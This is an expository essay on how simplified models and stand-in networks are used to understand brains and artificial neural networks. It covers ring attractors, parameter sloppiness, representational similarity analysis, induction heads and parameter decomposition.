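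Bast and colleagues stress that their result holds for one condition, the passive touch of a single whisker in an anaesthetised rat. The reduced models can't produce bursts of spikes, which are more common in awake animals. Another group had earlier imitated a detailed neuron over a wide range of inputs, but they needed a seven-layer artificial network, which is hard to interpret. Narrowing the condition made the model simple enough to understand, but a new condition may need a new model. Some neurons are simple under natural conditions anyway. *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions* reports that a single-layer model predicted the voltage of a detailed granule cell, a small neuron in the cerebellum, with 95 per cent accuracy.

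### The ring model of head direction

Toy models can also suggest a mechanism before anyone has observed it. Rats have head-direction cells, each of which fires most when the animal's head points in one direction. *A Model of the Neural Basis of the Rat's Sense of Direction* (Skaggs and colleagues, 1995) and *Representation of Spatial Orientation by the Intrinsic Dynamics of the Head-Direction Cell Ensemble* (Zhang, 1996) explained how such cells could store a direction. Both papers model the cells as a ring, arranged in order of preferred direction. Cells close together excite one another, and cells far apart inhibit one another. Activity then gathers into a single bump, whose position represents the direction of the head. The bump sustains itself when there is no input, and signals from the animal's turning move it round the ring.

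Two variables are enough to show the kind of memory this needs:

x′ = x(1 − x² − y²)  
y′ = y(1 − x² − y²)

The points at distance 1 from the centre form a circle of fixed points, so the angle of (x, y) can represent any direction. At (1, 0), the Jacobian is diagonal, with eigenvalue −2 for nudges away from the circle and 0 for nudges along it. The system therefore returns to the circle after a nudge away from it, but holds its new direction after a nudge along it.

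This memory depends on an exact balance. If we change the 1 in the first equation to 1.02, only two stable directions remain, at 0° and 180°. Near them, the eigenvalue along the original circle is −0.02, so a small deviation from either direction halves in about 35 units of time. A brain that stores direction in this way must either have well-balanced connections or use what the animal sees to correct the drift.

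In the models, the ring was only a convenient way of arranging the cells, and neighbours on the ring need not be neighbours in the rat's brain. The fruit fly, however, has a physical ring. Seelig and Jayaraman (2015), in *Neural Dynamics for Landmark Orientation and Angular Path Integration*, recorded from neurons in a ring-shaped structure in the centre of the fly's brain while the fly walked on a ball. A single bump of activity moved round the structure as the fly turned, even in the dark, and stayed in place when the fly stood still.

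A moving bump could just be a copy of signals from elsewhere. To test this, Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring Attractor Dynamics in the Drosophila Central Brain*, used light to activate neurons at a different place on the ring. A new bump formed there, the old one disappeared, and the circuit kept the new one after the light was off. They concluded that the circuit combines local excitation with inhibition across the whole ring, much as the models had proposed. This is strong evidence that the models describe how the fly's circuit actually works, and not only how it could work. The match is looser for mammals, whose cells form a ring in their activity but not in their physical layout.

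### Why a few combinations of parameters can be enough

A model with two or three quantities can sometimes predict a system with thousands, though it isn't obvious why. The Hodgkin-Huxley model of a neuron can be simplified because one gate is very fast and two others move together. The physicists Benjamin Machta, Mark Transtrum, James Sethna and their colleagues have proposed a more general reason, which they call sloppiness. In many models with many parameters, the behaviour depends strongly on a few combinations of the parameters and hardly at all on the rest.

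To find these combinations, a researcher computes the Jacobian J of the model's predictions with respect to its parameters, then finds the eigenvectors of Jᵀ·J, which is the same kind of table as the weight table in the previous section. Each eigenvector is a combination of parameters. The predictions depend strongly on combinations with large eigenvalues, called "stiff", and weakly on those with small eigenvalues, called "sloppy".

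Take a signal that is the sum of two decaying parts:

f(t) = exp(−k₁t) + exp(−k₂t)

The rates are k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 1.1, and we observe the signal at t = 1 and t = 3. The Jacobian is

| | nudge k₁ | nudge k₂ |
|---|---|---|
| change in f(1) | −0.368 | −0.333 |
| change in f(3) | −0.149 | −0.111 |

The eigenvalues of Jᵀ·J are about 0.280 and 0.0003. The stiff eigenvector is (0.75, 0.66), which nearly corresponds to raising both rates equally. The sloppy eigenvector is (0.66, −0.75), which nearly corresponds to raising one rate and lowering the other by the same amount. The change in the signal scales with the square root of the eigenvalue, so a small nudge along the stiff direction changes the signal about 31 times as much as an equal nudge along the sloppy direction.

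| Rates | f(1) | f(3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.1 | 0.7008 | 0.0867 |
| 1.1 and 1.2 | 0.6341 | 0.0642 |
| 1.05 and 1.05 | 0.6999 | 0.0857 |

Raising both rates by 0.1 clearly changes the signal, but replacing both with their average hardly changes it. We can therefore use a model with one parameter, 2·exp(−1.05t), whose error never exceeds 0.0013. This model merges the two parts rather than removing either, because the difference between their rates doesn't matter for these observations.

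In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013), Machta and colleagues applied this to particles that hop at random between the points of a line. After a single hop, the shape of the cloud of particles depends on the rate of every possible hop, but after many hops it depends almost entirely on how fast the cloud drifts and spreads. This is why the ordinary equation for diffusion works without any details of the hops. McKenzie makes the related point that, in physics generally, a description at one scale can often omit the details of the scales below it.

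What we observe determines which combinations are sloppy. By t = 20, the true signal in the example is 54 per cent larger than the one-parameter model predicts, because the faster part has decayed more than the slower one. Both values are then only about two billionths, so the absolute error is too small to notice. The error would matter a great deal to someone who could measure only the late signal and needed its relative size.

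### Different circuits with the same behaviour

Sloppiness makes behaviour easier to predict but the mechanism harder to infer. If our measurements in the decay example had errors of 0.01, we could not distinguish rates of 1 and 1.1 from two equal rates, so we could not use a good fit to determine whether the signal had one source or two.

*Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) showed that models of a small biological circuit can behave alike even when their parameters are very different. The circuit produces the pyloric rhythm, which drives stomach muscles in crabs and lobsters. Three groups of neurons fire repeatedly in a fixed order. The researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-neuron model, varying the neurons' electrical properties and the strengths of the synapses. About a fifth fired in the right order. Roughly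 450,000, or 2 per cent of all versions, also matched recordings from real lobsters in cycle length and the timing of each neuron.

The strength of a given synapse could be very different in two successful circuits with almost the same rhythm. If a researcher had built only one of these circuits and found that it matched the lobster's rhythm, it would have been a mistake to conclude that the lobster's synapses have the same strengths.

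Averaging the successful models does not solve the problem. In *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, Golowasch and colleagues (2002) averaged the properties of model neurons that all fired in one way, and found that the resulting model could fire in a different way. This can happen if the successful settings lie on a circle, like the fixed points in the direction example, because their average is the centre, which is not one of them.

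More data of the same kind may not help either, since the candidate circuits all reproduce it. A researcher has to find a condition in which the circuits behave differently, for instance by weakening one synapse in the animal and in each model. Each circuit depends on that synapse to a different degree, so weakening it may stop the rhythm in one and barely affect it in another.

### Simplified transformers on new kinds of input

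A reduced model of an artificial network can also match it as long as the inputs are familiar. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this with small transformers in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They simplified part of a trained network and compared the simplified version with the original on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

The first task was to close brackets correctly. A two-layer network trained on 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The researchers then tested it on sets of 20,000 sequences. One set repeated patterns of opening and closing from training, with different types of bracket. Others used new patterns, and one had deeper nesting than any training sequence. The researchers scored the network on closing brackets at least 10 positions after their partners, so it could not succeed by using only the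 last few symbols. It was perfect on familiar patterns, almost perfect on new ones and about 75 per cent accurate on the deeper sequences.

The second layer uses an attention head to find the matching bracket. At each position, the head computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with another list, called a key, at every earlier position. The better a key matches the query, the more information the head takes from that position. In this network, the queries and keys seem to represent how deeply nested each position is.

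Each query and key consisted of 32 numbers. The researchers recorded them on 1,000 training sequences, found their main directions with a singular value decomposition and kept only the strongest few. With as few as four directions, the simplified network made the same predictions as the original on nearly all familiar patterns. On new patterns, its predictions differed considerably from the original's, which were still almost always right. Grouping the queries and keys into clusters and replacing each with the centre of its cluster led to the same problem.

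The familiar patterns were also shorter, with at most 30 symbols, so length might have explained the difference. Friedman and colleagues tested new patterns of up to 32 symbols separately, and the simplified network was less faithful on these too. It tended to attend to a position whose depth was wrong by an even number. The strongest directions recorded whether the depth was odd or even, which is often enough in simple sequences. The simplification had removed the weaker directions, which held finer information about depth.

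A simplification can also make a network look better than it is. The researchers made the head take all its information from the best-matching position, instead of reducing the queries and keys. This version agreed closely with the original on new patterns but was slightly more accurate on the deeper sequences. Someone who studied only the simplified version would overestimate how well the original handles deep nesting. The original sometimes failed even when the right position was the best match, because it also took information from other positions.

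The researchers repeated the first kind of test on networks that predict the next character of computer code. These networks had four layers with four heads each and were trained on Java functions. The researchers simplified one head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. Agreement was higher on new Java functions than on functions in JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was largest for a head that seems to copy words from earlier in the text. When the researchers kept 16 of its 64 directions, agreement on repeated words was 75 per cent in Java and as low as 61 per cent in the other languages. Agreement was not clearly lower on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because ordinary code gives other clues about which bracket comes next.

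The directions in which activations vary most can be the wrong ones to keep. Suppose an output is a + 20b, where a and b are activations along two directions. In familiar data, a typically varies by 1 and b by 0.01, so b accounts for only one ten-thousandth of the variance. A model that drops b makes a typical error of 0.2, but in new data where b varies by 1, the typical error is 20. Choosing directions by their effect on the output, measured with a Jacobian, would keep b. But this works only if b affects the output on the inputs where we take the derivatives. If a later unit responds to b only above a threshold that familiar data doesn't reach, the derivative with respect to b is zero on that data.

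The researchers suggest including more varied inputs when fitting the simplification, which should help, though a rare feature may still be too weak to be included. Neuroscientists had the same difficulty with the retina, which they studied for a long time using simple bars and grids. More natural images later revealed cells that respond only when an object moves differently from its background. No model fitted to the bars and grids could have included that behaviour, however well it predicted the cells' responses to them.

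## Using one neural network as a model of another

Researchers also use one neural network as a stand-in for another that is harder to study. An artificial network can stand in for an area of the brain, or a small language model for a large one. Researchers who draw conclusions about a type of network from a single trained example are also using one training run as a stand-in for the others.

In each case, the stand-in resembles the target in a way that researchers can measure in both, and they infer that the target shares some other property of the stand-in that they can't easily measure in the target. This works only if whatever produces the resemblance also produces the property. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, use the example of a digital clock that perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical one. We can safely use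 the digital clock to infer what the mechanical clock will show in an hour, but finding a circuit board inside it gives us no reason to expect one in the mechanical clock.

### Linear prediction and representational similarity

Early comparisons relied on judgement. *Model-Brain Mapping Methods* (Kazemian, 2025) describes a 1988 study in which Zipser and Andersen trained a small network to work out where an object is relative to the head from the position of its image on the retina and the position of the eye. The researchers compared the network with part of a monkey's cortex by eye, and found that its hidden units responded to different positions in much the same patterns as the neurons there. A review cited in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* counts well over 30 numerical methods for making comparisons. Two are especially common in comparisons with the brain.

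One is linear prediction. Researchers show the same images to an animal and a network, then predict a neuron's response to each image s from the network's activations:

predicted response = w1·a1(s) + w2·a2(s) + … + b

They fit the weights and the constant b on some of the images and test the prediction on the rest. A common score is

R² = 1 − Σ(r − r̂)² / Σ(r − r̄)²

Here r is the neuron's actual response, r̂ is the predicted response and r̄ is the neuron's average response. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the average every time scores 0.

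A neuron's response to the same image varies from one showing to the next, so even the right model would not predict the responses perfectly. To estimate how much of the response is repeatable, researchers split the repeated showings into two halves and correlate the responses in one half with those in the other. Kazemian points out that a model that explains 20 per cent of the variance could be poor or as good as the recordings allow.

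The other method is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares the two systems without matching their units. For each system separately, researchers measure the distance between the activations h for every pair of images i and j, then correlate the two lists of distances:

d(i, j) = ‖h(i) − h(j)‖

RSA score = correlation between d(network) and d(brain)

With 100 images, each list has 4,950 distances. A high score means that the two systems tend to treat the same pairs of images as similar. Researchers don't have to fit any weights, but they must choose a measure of distance. Grujičić and Illari note in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics* that researchers seldom justify this choice carefully, although different measures can lead to different conclusions.

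### Same function, different scores

Both methods can mislead even when the networks are tiny. Here are three networks with inputs x1 and x2:

| Network | Hidden units | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | h1 = x1, h2 = x2 | y1 = h1, y2 = h2 |
| Scaled | h1 = 10·x1, h2 = x2 | y1 = h1/10, y2 = h2 |
| Swapped | h1 = x1, h2 = x2 | y1 = h2, y2 = h1 |

The plain and scaled networks give the same outputs for every input, because the scaled network's readout cancels the factor of 10. But the distances between their hidden activations are different:

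| Pair of inputs | Distance in the plain network | Distance in the scaled network |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 1 | 10 |
| (0, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.41 | 10.05 |

The two lists correlate at 0.50, so the networks look only moderately similar under RSA. The plain and swapped networks have an RSA score of 1, although their outputs differ whenever x1 and x2 differ. Linear prediction gives a perfect score in both comparisons. It is correctly unaffected by the scaling, but it can't detect the swap because it doesn't use the readout.

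Linear prediction between two networks can also work better in one direction than the other. Suppose one network has hidden units for two independent inputs, x1 and x2, but its output uses only x1, while another network has a hidden unit only for x1. The two networks can compute the same function. The first network's hidden units predict the second's perfectly, but the second's can't predict the first's unit for x2 at all.

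In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) found the same pattern in simulations of linear networks with one hidden layer. Whether the hidden layers carried irrelevant information affected R² more than whether the networks computed the same function. They also trained a ReLU network on handwritten digits and altered its hidden activations for 1,024 images so that a plot of them together looked like two elephants. The network still put every training image in the same class as before.

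RSA can fail without any change in scale. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four model neurons that represent a direction, with preferred directions 90° apart. If the preferred directions are north, east, south and west, each of these directions activates a single neuron, so the activations for north and east have a dot product of 0. If we turn all four preferred directions by 45°, north and east each activate two neurons and share one of them, so the dot product rises to 0.5. A linear readout can recover every direction exactly from either set of neurons. Two animals could therefore have equally good direction cells but different similarity matrices.

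RSA is easier to interpret when something limits how a network can represent its task. Braun and colleagues prove that the need to tolerate random noise in the weights is one such limit for their linear networks. With suitably scaled noise, the expected error rises with the sum of the squared hidden activations and the squared readout weights. For the three inputs in the table, this sum is 2 + 2 = 4 in the plain network, the lowest possible value for this function, and 101 + 1.01 ≈ 102 in the scaled network. All the networks with the lowest value have the same similarity matrix. Neither noise in the inputs nor good performance on new data imposes this limit. A researcher would therefore need evidence that both systems have had to cope with noisy weights, not only that they perform similarly on the task.

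There is also evidence in favour of representational similarity. In the experiments of *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), networks with nearly identical representations almost always had high functional similarity, although many functionally similar networks had very different representations. Despite the apparent conflict, this result is compatible with the swapped network if functional similarity means that a suitable readout could do equally well with either set of activations, since the swapped network differs only in its actual readout.

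Training choices can affect the similarity score too. Grant, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Use case determines the validity of neural systems comparisons*, trained networks on the same task and found that the size of their initial weights could make them look similar or different. Very wide networks with large initial weights looked similar even when trained on different tasks. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports RSA scores for networks trained to output two features of varying difficulty. The scores did not depend only on how many features two networks shared, because networks represent some features more strongly than others.

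### Images that control neurons

Networks trained to recognise objects in photographs can predict the responses of neurons in the visual cortex, despite not being trained to imitate a brain. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo tested these predictions more stringently in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (2019). They recorded from V4, an intermediate stage of visual processing, in macaque monkeys, and fitted a linear model to predict each recording site's activity from a network's activations.

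The researchers then used the model to design images that would strongly activate chosen sites. The derivative of the predicted response with respect to each pixel shows how to change an image to raise the prediction, and a program can repeat this step many times. When the monkeys saw the resulting images, the targeted sites fired more strongly than they naturally do. The researchers also designed images to activate one site while keeping the other recorded sites quiet. This control was imperfect, but better than any earlier method had achieved.

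This is better evidence than a high R² on ordinary photographs, because the images were of a new kind and the researchers used the model to choose an intervention. It suggests that the network can predict how V4 responds to new images. Grujičić and Illari agree that this is progress in prediction and control, but argue that it doesn't explain how V4 helps an animal recognise objects. A network could predict what makes a site fire without containing the mechanism that uses the site's signal.

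### The dispute over vision models

Bowers and colleagues argue that researchers have read far too much into such predictions. Brain-Score, for example, is a benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict brain recordings and behaviour. Bowers and colleagues criticise such benchmarks for averaging over many images instead of varying one feature at a time, which means a network can score well for the wrong reason.

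Several of them had already built an example. They added a small patch of pixels to each photograph, in a position that depended on the object's category, and trained a network, which learned to classify the images by the patch. They placed the patches of two categories close together if the categories produced similar activity in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. The network's RSA score with that area was as high as that of a network trained on ordinary photographs. In further experiments, the patches also greatly improved linear prediction, wherever they were placed.

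Bowers and colleagues add that even untrained networks often predict brain recordings fairly well, so the scores do not depend only on what a network has learned. Rankings can also change with the set of recordings used. One network scored 0.783 and ranked in the top 10 on a set of recordings from V1, the first visual area of the cortex. On another set from the same area, it scored 0.245 and ranked outside the top 110.

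The patches show that a high score can come from a shortcut, but not how often it does. A shortcut is a less likely explanation for the V4 experiment, because a chance correlation in ordinary photographs would probably not hold in the designed images. But even if the network and V4 share some features, such as texture, the network and the whole animal could recognise objects in different ways. People who see a cat's outline filled with elephant skin usually call it a cat, while many networks rely more on the skin. Researchers found this difference by varying shape and texture separately, and an average score would not have revealed it.

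Other researchers published replies alongside the criticism. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, accept that current networks fail to explain many psychological findings, but argue that networks are a language for stating hypotheses, so the failure of some doesn't refute the whole approach. They also want models to account for both controlled experiments and large sets of natural images. DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023), in *Let's move forward*, object that Bowers and colleagues offer no better model, and defend shared benchmarks that researchers can extend with new tests.

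The replies disagree about whether the gap is closing. Wichmann and colleagues (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, point out that some newer networks rely on shape about as much as people do. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, report that the mismatch with human strategies worsens as networks grow. Both could be right, because a network can become more like people in one respect and less so in another.

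In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023), Bowers and colleagues agree that neural networks will have an important role in modelling vision. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much a good prediction shows. The criticism is strong against the claim that a top score identifies the brain's mechanism, but much weaker against using a network to choose the next experiment, since the experiment will show whether the prediction was right.

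### Grid cells and the modeller's choices

Some researchers train a network on a task that they think the brain performs, then compare the resulting units with neurons. A well-known case is grid cells, which are neurons in the entorhinal cortex of rats and other mammals. Each grid cell fires when the animal is at any of many places in a room, and these places form a regular triangular pattern. Several groups trained recurrent networks to track an animal's position from its speed and direction, and found units with similar patterns. This suggested that grid cells exist because they are a good solution to that task.

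Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested this idea in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, training more than 11,000 networks with different settings. Most of the networks learned to track position, but few developed grid-like units. Whether grids appeared depended heavily on how the researchers represented position in the desired output. Grids did not appear when they used a pair of coordinates, but did appear when they used certain kinds of simulated place cells, each excited near one location and inhibited in a ring around it. These regions had to be the right size, and their size also determined the spacing of the grid.

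Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that earlier theory had predicted which settings would produce grids. If so, the grids did not arise by chance. But the theory also implies that tracking position is not enough to produce them, so the networks alone can't show why the brain has grid cells. Supporters of the explanation would need independent evidence that the brain has a training signal of the required form.

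### What recurs across training runs

Two training runs of the same program usually start with different random weights. If a feature appears in only one run, a researcher can't assume that other networks of the same type will have it.

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image networks that differed only in their random starting weights and reached almost identical accuracies, between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent. They correlated every unit in one network with every unit in the same layer of another to find the best matches. In the first layer, correlations ranged from close to 1 for the best-matched units to about 0.3 for the worst-matched. On average, matches were closest in the first layer and poorest in the fourth.

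Li and colleagues also found that networks can share a group of features without sharing the individual units. The two-unit network from the first section shows how this is possible. If one run has hidden units x1 and x2, and another has (x1 + x2)/√2 and (x1 − x2)/√2, no pair of units has a correlation above 0.71, but each hidden layer predicts the other perfectly. Comparing only single units would therefore make the runs look much less similar than they are.

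More recent work on language models has also found few shared units. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five GPT-2 models that started from different random weights. Over 100 million tokens, only 1 to 5 per cent of units consistently responded to the same inputs as a unit in the other models. Most of these shared units had a clear interpretation, so recurrence is a useful way to choose units for further study. However, a unit that doesn't recur may still contribute to a direction that does.

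Sparse autoencoders can also learn different features from one training run to the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with different random starting weights on the activations of the same language model. For one large autoencoder, only about 30 per cent of the features were shared between runs. Researchers should therefore check how much two autoencoders differ on one network before concluding from autoencoder features that two networks differ.

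### From small language models to large ones

Small language models take less compute to train and are easier to analyse, so researchers often look for a mechanism in a small model first. One example is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated phrases. If "Captain Okafor" appears in a text and "Captain" appears again later, an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely as the next word.

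First, a head in an earlier layer records, at each position, which token came just before. The induction head then attends to a position where the recorded token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position. In the example, the current token is "Captain", so the head attends to "Okafor", which followed "Captain" earlier, and copies it.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) investigated whether these heads explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its later predictions. In small attention-only models, ablation gave strong evidence that they do. In larger models, the evidence was only correlational. The researchers found heads that behaved the same way and formed at about the time in-context learning suddenly improved, but other changes at that time could have caused the improvement.

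In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) later ablated heads in 12 language models and tested whether the models could infer a task from a few examples in the prompt. Performance depended mainly on another type of head, which represents the task the examples have in common, especially in the larger models. Many of these heads had started as induction heads earlier in training. Researchers who studied small models were therefore right to expect induction heads in large ones, but they could not have learned from the small models how much the large ones would depend on induction heads for this kind of task.

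A small model is also a poor stand-in if it lacks the ability being studied, as GPT-2 did in Han and colleagues' experiments on reasoning. Some findings do carry over between models, such as the clusters that Gordon and colleagues found.

### When a stand-in supports an inference

How much a stand-in network has to share with its target depends on what the researcher wants to infer. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) distinguish between a tool, which is useful for its results, and a model, which represents a theory of how something works. A network that designs images to activate neurons can be a good tool even if its mechanism is nothing like the brain's, as long as it accurately predicts the neurons' responses to the kind of images it designs. To infer something about the mechanism, the researcher also needs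 a reason to think that no other mechanism would produce the same resemblance.

Researchers can look for such a reason by building several stand-ins that match the target equally well but differ in their training, size or design. If only some of them have the property, the match can't be the reason to expect it in the target. The grid-cell networks failed this test because most of them tracked position without grids. If every stand-in has the property, the inference is stronger, but only as far as the stand-ins cover the realistic alternatives. A few similar networks are not enough, because very different circuits can produce the same behaviour, as the models of the lobster's stomach rhythm showed.

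Researchers also need to know what scores to expect from a good match and a bad one. An untrained network of the same design gives the score a stand-in can get without learning anything, and comparing one animal with another can give an upper reference score. Kazemian describes a method that looks for the narrowest type of mapping that still predicts one animal's responses from another's in the same brain area, then applies that type to the network. Researchers used it on recordings from 31 mice to check whether a mapping could match the same area across animals while still distinguishing six different areas. A mapping that makes every area look alike is too flexible to show that a network resembles any one of them.

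The most direct evidence comes from intervening in both networks. Suppose a researcher finds that removing a group of attention heads from a small language model damages an ability, and predicts that removing the matching heads from a large one will damage the same ability. As in the cluster experiments, they should compare the damage with that from removing random groups of the same size. If removing the matching heads from the large model does no more harm than removing random ones, it may use another mechanism or have a backup. To distinguish these, the researcher would have to look for heads that take over when the matching ones are removed.

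## Describing the whole system's behaviour instead of its parts

Many questions about a language model concern the whole system rather than parts such as attention heads and units. A company may want to know whether its model is honest, or whether training it on one narrow task will change how it behaves elsewhere. Some researchers think studying parts is a poor way to answer such questions, and prefer to describe the system's overall behaviour or the training behind it. Their reasons differ, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

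### The argument from kings and molecules

The most sweeping criticism is in the forum post that called the study of weights and activations close to hopeless. Its author is tailcalled, who in *Latent variable models, network models, and linear diffusion of sparse lognormals* also holds that understanding life takes careful study of individual cases, not just statistics. The post's argument has five steps:

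1. Nobody can understand a king by studying his molecules. Kings exist because of what happens between farmers and bandits. Any trace of this in the king's molecules is spread so thinly that missing a few of them could lose it.
2. A neural network is also a product of larger patterns in the world, which leave imprints on it during training.
3. These imprints have no reason to gather in one place, either in the weights or in the activations.
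4. Studying weights and activations is therefore unlikely to reveal anything important.
5. It is better to study how the outside world shapes the network. For current language models, the most promising way is to compare, qualitatively, how different companies' training affects their models.

The author concedes that the influence of training data is hard to trace because the data are a jumble, and that future networks may have designs that concentrate their representations.

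The analogy in the first step fits a network only loosely. Training adjusts every weight to improve the network's predictions, but no similar process adjusts a king's molecules to make him a better king. We therefore have more reason to expect useful structure in the weights than in the molecules.

### Scattered imprints and shared concepts

Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. The reply mentioned in the first section suggests that a pattern scattered in one representation may be simple in another. Another reader pointed out that neuroscientists can study the brain even though nothing important is located in a single cell.

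The author answered that the algorithms that matter are not contained in the network's internal computation. To write even a paragraph, a language model has to read back each token it produces, and interpretability researchers rarely model this loop. The Jacobian lens, for example, measures effects on later positions in a fixed text, but not how one chosen word changes the choice of the next. This is a real gap, but it is a separate argument from step 3, and researchers could still learn how the network chooses each token.

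A different reply disputes step 3 itself. To reason about kings, a network has to recognise whether farmers need protection. Many inferences depend on this distinction, so there is some pressure for them all to use one shared feature. If 50 inferences need the feature and computing it takes 1,000 weights, separate copies would take 50,000 weights, while one copy with a connection to each inference would take 1,050. A shared copy also improves with every example that trains any of the 50 inferences. The reader who made this reply accepted that the weights may still be scattered, and claimed only that the activations should be concentrated.

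The swaps with the Jacobian lens partly support this. Replacing one concept could change the answers to many kinds of question, so different inferences share some activations. But swapping Spanish for French did not change the language the model wrote in, so at least one use of the concept must depend on something else.

In response, the author distinguished four things that "king" could mean: the conflict that gives rise to kings, the whole institution with its effects on the kingdom, the physical king, and symbols such as the word "king". Language models surely represent the symbols. The author thinks they don't represent the institution at all, because they were trained on only scattered pieces of it. If so, features from sparse autoencoders would describe text rather than reality.

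This answer shifts the argument from where a network stores what it has learned, the subject of step 3, to how much of the world it has learned. Another reader replied that language models learn to predict text, so an explanation needs features of text. For instance, removing a gender feature changes the probabilities of pronouns.

The two also discussed testing whether one feature affects both a model's use of pronouns and its knowledge of anisogamy, the difference in size between eggs and sperm. The reader had examined only a model with 70 million parameters and did not expect to find such a feature there. The author accepted that GPT-4o can explain the connection, but doubted that it lies in the weights or activations. Removing directions from a larger model could help settle this. If removing one direction damaged both abilities, and removing random directions damaged neither, the author's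 position would be hard to maintain.

### Parameter decomposition

If mechanisms are scattered over many weights, researchers need a way to collect the pieces of each one. In parameter decomposition, they try to do this by writing a network's weights as a sum of simple parts, most of which the network doesn't need on any given input. Two versions from 2025 recovered known mechanisms in toy networks, including some that work on features in superposition. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a third version to a small but complete language model.

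The two-unit network from the first section shows the idea. Its first layer of weights is the sum of two tables:

| | From x1 | From x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Part A, to h1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Part A, to h2 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Part B, to h1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Part B, to h2 | 0 | −0.71 |

On the input (1, 0), part B contributes nothing, so we can switch it off without changing the output. If we divided the same weights by hidden unit instead, we would need both pieces, because removing either one moves y2 from 0 to 0.5 or −0.5. The first division is better because it gives each input its own part, although each part uses both hidden units. When x1 and x2 are both active, we still need both parts, so the method only helps if a network doesn't use all its parts at once.

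Each part is a rank-one matrix, meaning that it reads one direction and writes to one direction. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which is how the method copes with superposition. A second network estimates the importance g of each part at each token, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (essential). Training then minimises a loss with five terms:

loss = β₁ × error under the worst ablations + β₂ × error under random ablations + β₃ × total importance + β₄ × penalty for frequent use + β₅ × leftover weights

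The first two terms test whether the unimportant parts are really unimportant. A part with g = 0.3 may be scaled by any factor between 0.3 and 1, and the network's output should stay almost the same whatever combination of scalings is used. The first term uses a program to search for the combination that changes the output most, and the second samples combinations at random. The third term favours using few parts on each input, and the fourth discourages parts that serve many unrelated purposes. The last keeps the sum of the parts close to the original weights.

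Testing every combination is stricter than removing all the unimportant parts together. Suppose one part adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so neither would seem to matter if they were only removed together. Under the stricter test, both count as important because removing either one alone changes the score by 5.

The language model had four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 of its weight matrices, all except those that convert tokens to and from activations. About 10,000 parts remained in use after training, and on average only 205 of them had any importance at a given token. To judge how much the decomposition had degraded the model, the researchers worked out how early in training the original model had reached the same loss as the decomposed one.

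| Parts in use | Loss | Point in the original's training with the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant parts weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The losses look close, but a model improves slowly late in training, so a small rise can undo most of its progress. The decomposition did worse when the researchers searched for damaging ablations. After 20 steps of search, the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the original's, a standard measure that is zero when predictions are identical, was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25.3, compared with 67.2 when the researchers set all the weight matrices to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not survive every possible attack, but they accept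 that theirs is not robust to searches this long.

They also compared parameter decomposition with transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation with a sparse set of features. With each method's usual training, parameter decomposition gave a lower loss for the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when all the methods had the same training objective, though parameter decomposition performed better when the test differed from the training. Some parts still seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the incoming signal was positive or negative.

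The results count against step 4. Some of the parts in the attention layers stretch across several heads and still have a recognisable function, and the researchers used their understanding of the parts to edit how the model predicts emoticons. This suggests that scattered structure can be understood, at least in a small model. In the discussion, the forum post's author had imagined a similar method that would divide a network's weights into a sum of contributions from plants, animals, fungi and so on. Parameter decomposition, however, divides the weights by when the network uses them, not by which part of the world they came from. Nobody has yet shown that 10,000 such parts can together explain something as broad as honesty.

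### Learning rules instead of trained weights

Even a perfect decomposition could be too long to understand. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that understanding requires a compact description. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording think these probably can't be described compactly.

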